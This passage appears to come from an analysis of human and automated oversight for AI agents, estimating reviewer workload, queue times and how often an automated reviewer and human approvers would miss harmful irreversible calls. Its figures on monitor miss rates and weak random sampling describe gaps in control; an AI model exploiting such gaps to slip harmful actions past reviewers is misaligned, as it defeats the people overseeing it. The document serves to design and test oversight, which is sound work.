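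An automated reviewer checks the other calls that leave the sandbox. If it allows a call that can't be undone, such as a payment or an email to a customer, a person must also approve it. The approval prompt quotes the user's request and states the consequence of the call. An approval request is refused if nobody answers it within ten minutes, and an alert left unanswered for that long pauses the session. When nobody is on duty, agents can work only inside the sandbox.

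The table uses OpenAI's figure for calls that leave the sandbox (7.2%) and Anthropic's for irreversible calls (0.8%). The automated reviewer refuses about 1% of the calls it checks, as Codex's did. The number of blocked calls and the review times are assumptions. The table allows two minutes for an irreversible action, almost four times as long as Hossain and colleagues' participants needed, because real cases take longer to understand.

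| What happens | Cases per day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call runs inside the sandbox without review | 7,424 | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed rule blocks a call | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| The automated reviewer alone allows a call | 491 | 0 | 0 |
| A person checks a call that the automated reviewer refused | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| A person judges an irreversible call | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| A person judges a seeded test | 4 | 2 | 8 |
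| A person answers an alert about a whole session | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| A user approves the plan for a session | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| An independent reader reads a random session | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| The independent reader searches for named patterns | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| The independent reader prepares tests and checks the results | 1 | 30 | 30 |

The total is 8.6 hours a day, compared with 133 hours if people spent a minute on every call. Users spend 3.3 of those hours on their own plans, the reviewer on duty needs three, and the independent reader needs a little over two. Several engineers could share the duty in one-hour turns and do some of their other work without an agent.

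The reviewer on duty would be busy 38% of the time, so requests would wait about a minute and a half on average and the reviewer would have little reason to rush. With 130 agents, the same reviewer would be busy 98% of the time, so the firm would need a second reviewer well before it reached that number.

The random sample is the weakest part of the design. If one session a day contains the same bad habit, a reader who reviews 5% of sessions and never misses a problem in them would need 59 working days for a 95% chance of finding it. Doubling the sample would halve that time but add 75 minutes of reading a day. For known problems, the searches are a much better use of the reader's time.

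Suppose that one call in 10,000 is harmful, or four a week, that all four leave the sandbox and that half can't be undone. With a miss rate of 17%, the automated reviewer would let one irreversible harmful call through to a person about every three weeks. Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the model had missed, so reviewers like them would stop almost none of these calls. If the firm's reviewers did as well as Hossain and colleagues' participants did with the best prompt, one such call would get past them only about every three months.

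The seeded tests would show which of these estimates is closer. They should imitate actions that the automated reviewer lets through, because only a person can stop those. Four tests a day make about 80 a month, enough to measure the team's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If reviewers catch 60 of the 80, their approval is a useful safeguard, but if they catch only 10, the firm should stop letting its agents take the most dangerous actions, however the prompts are designed.
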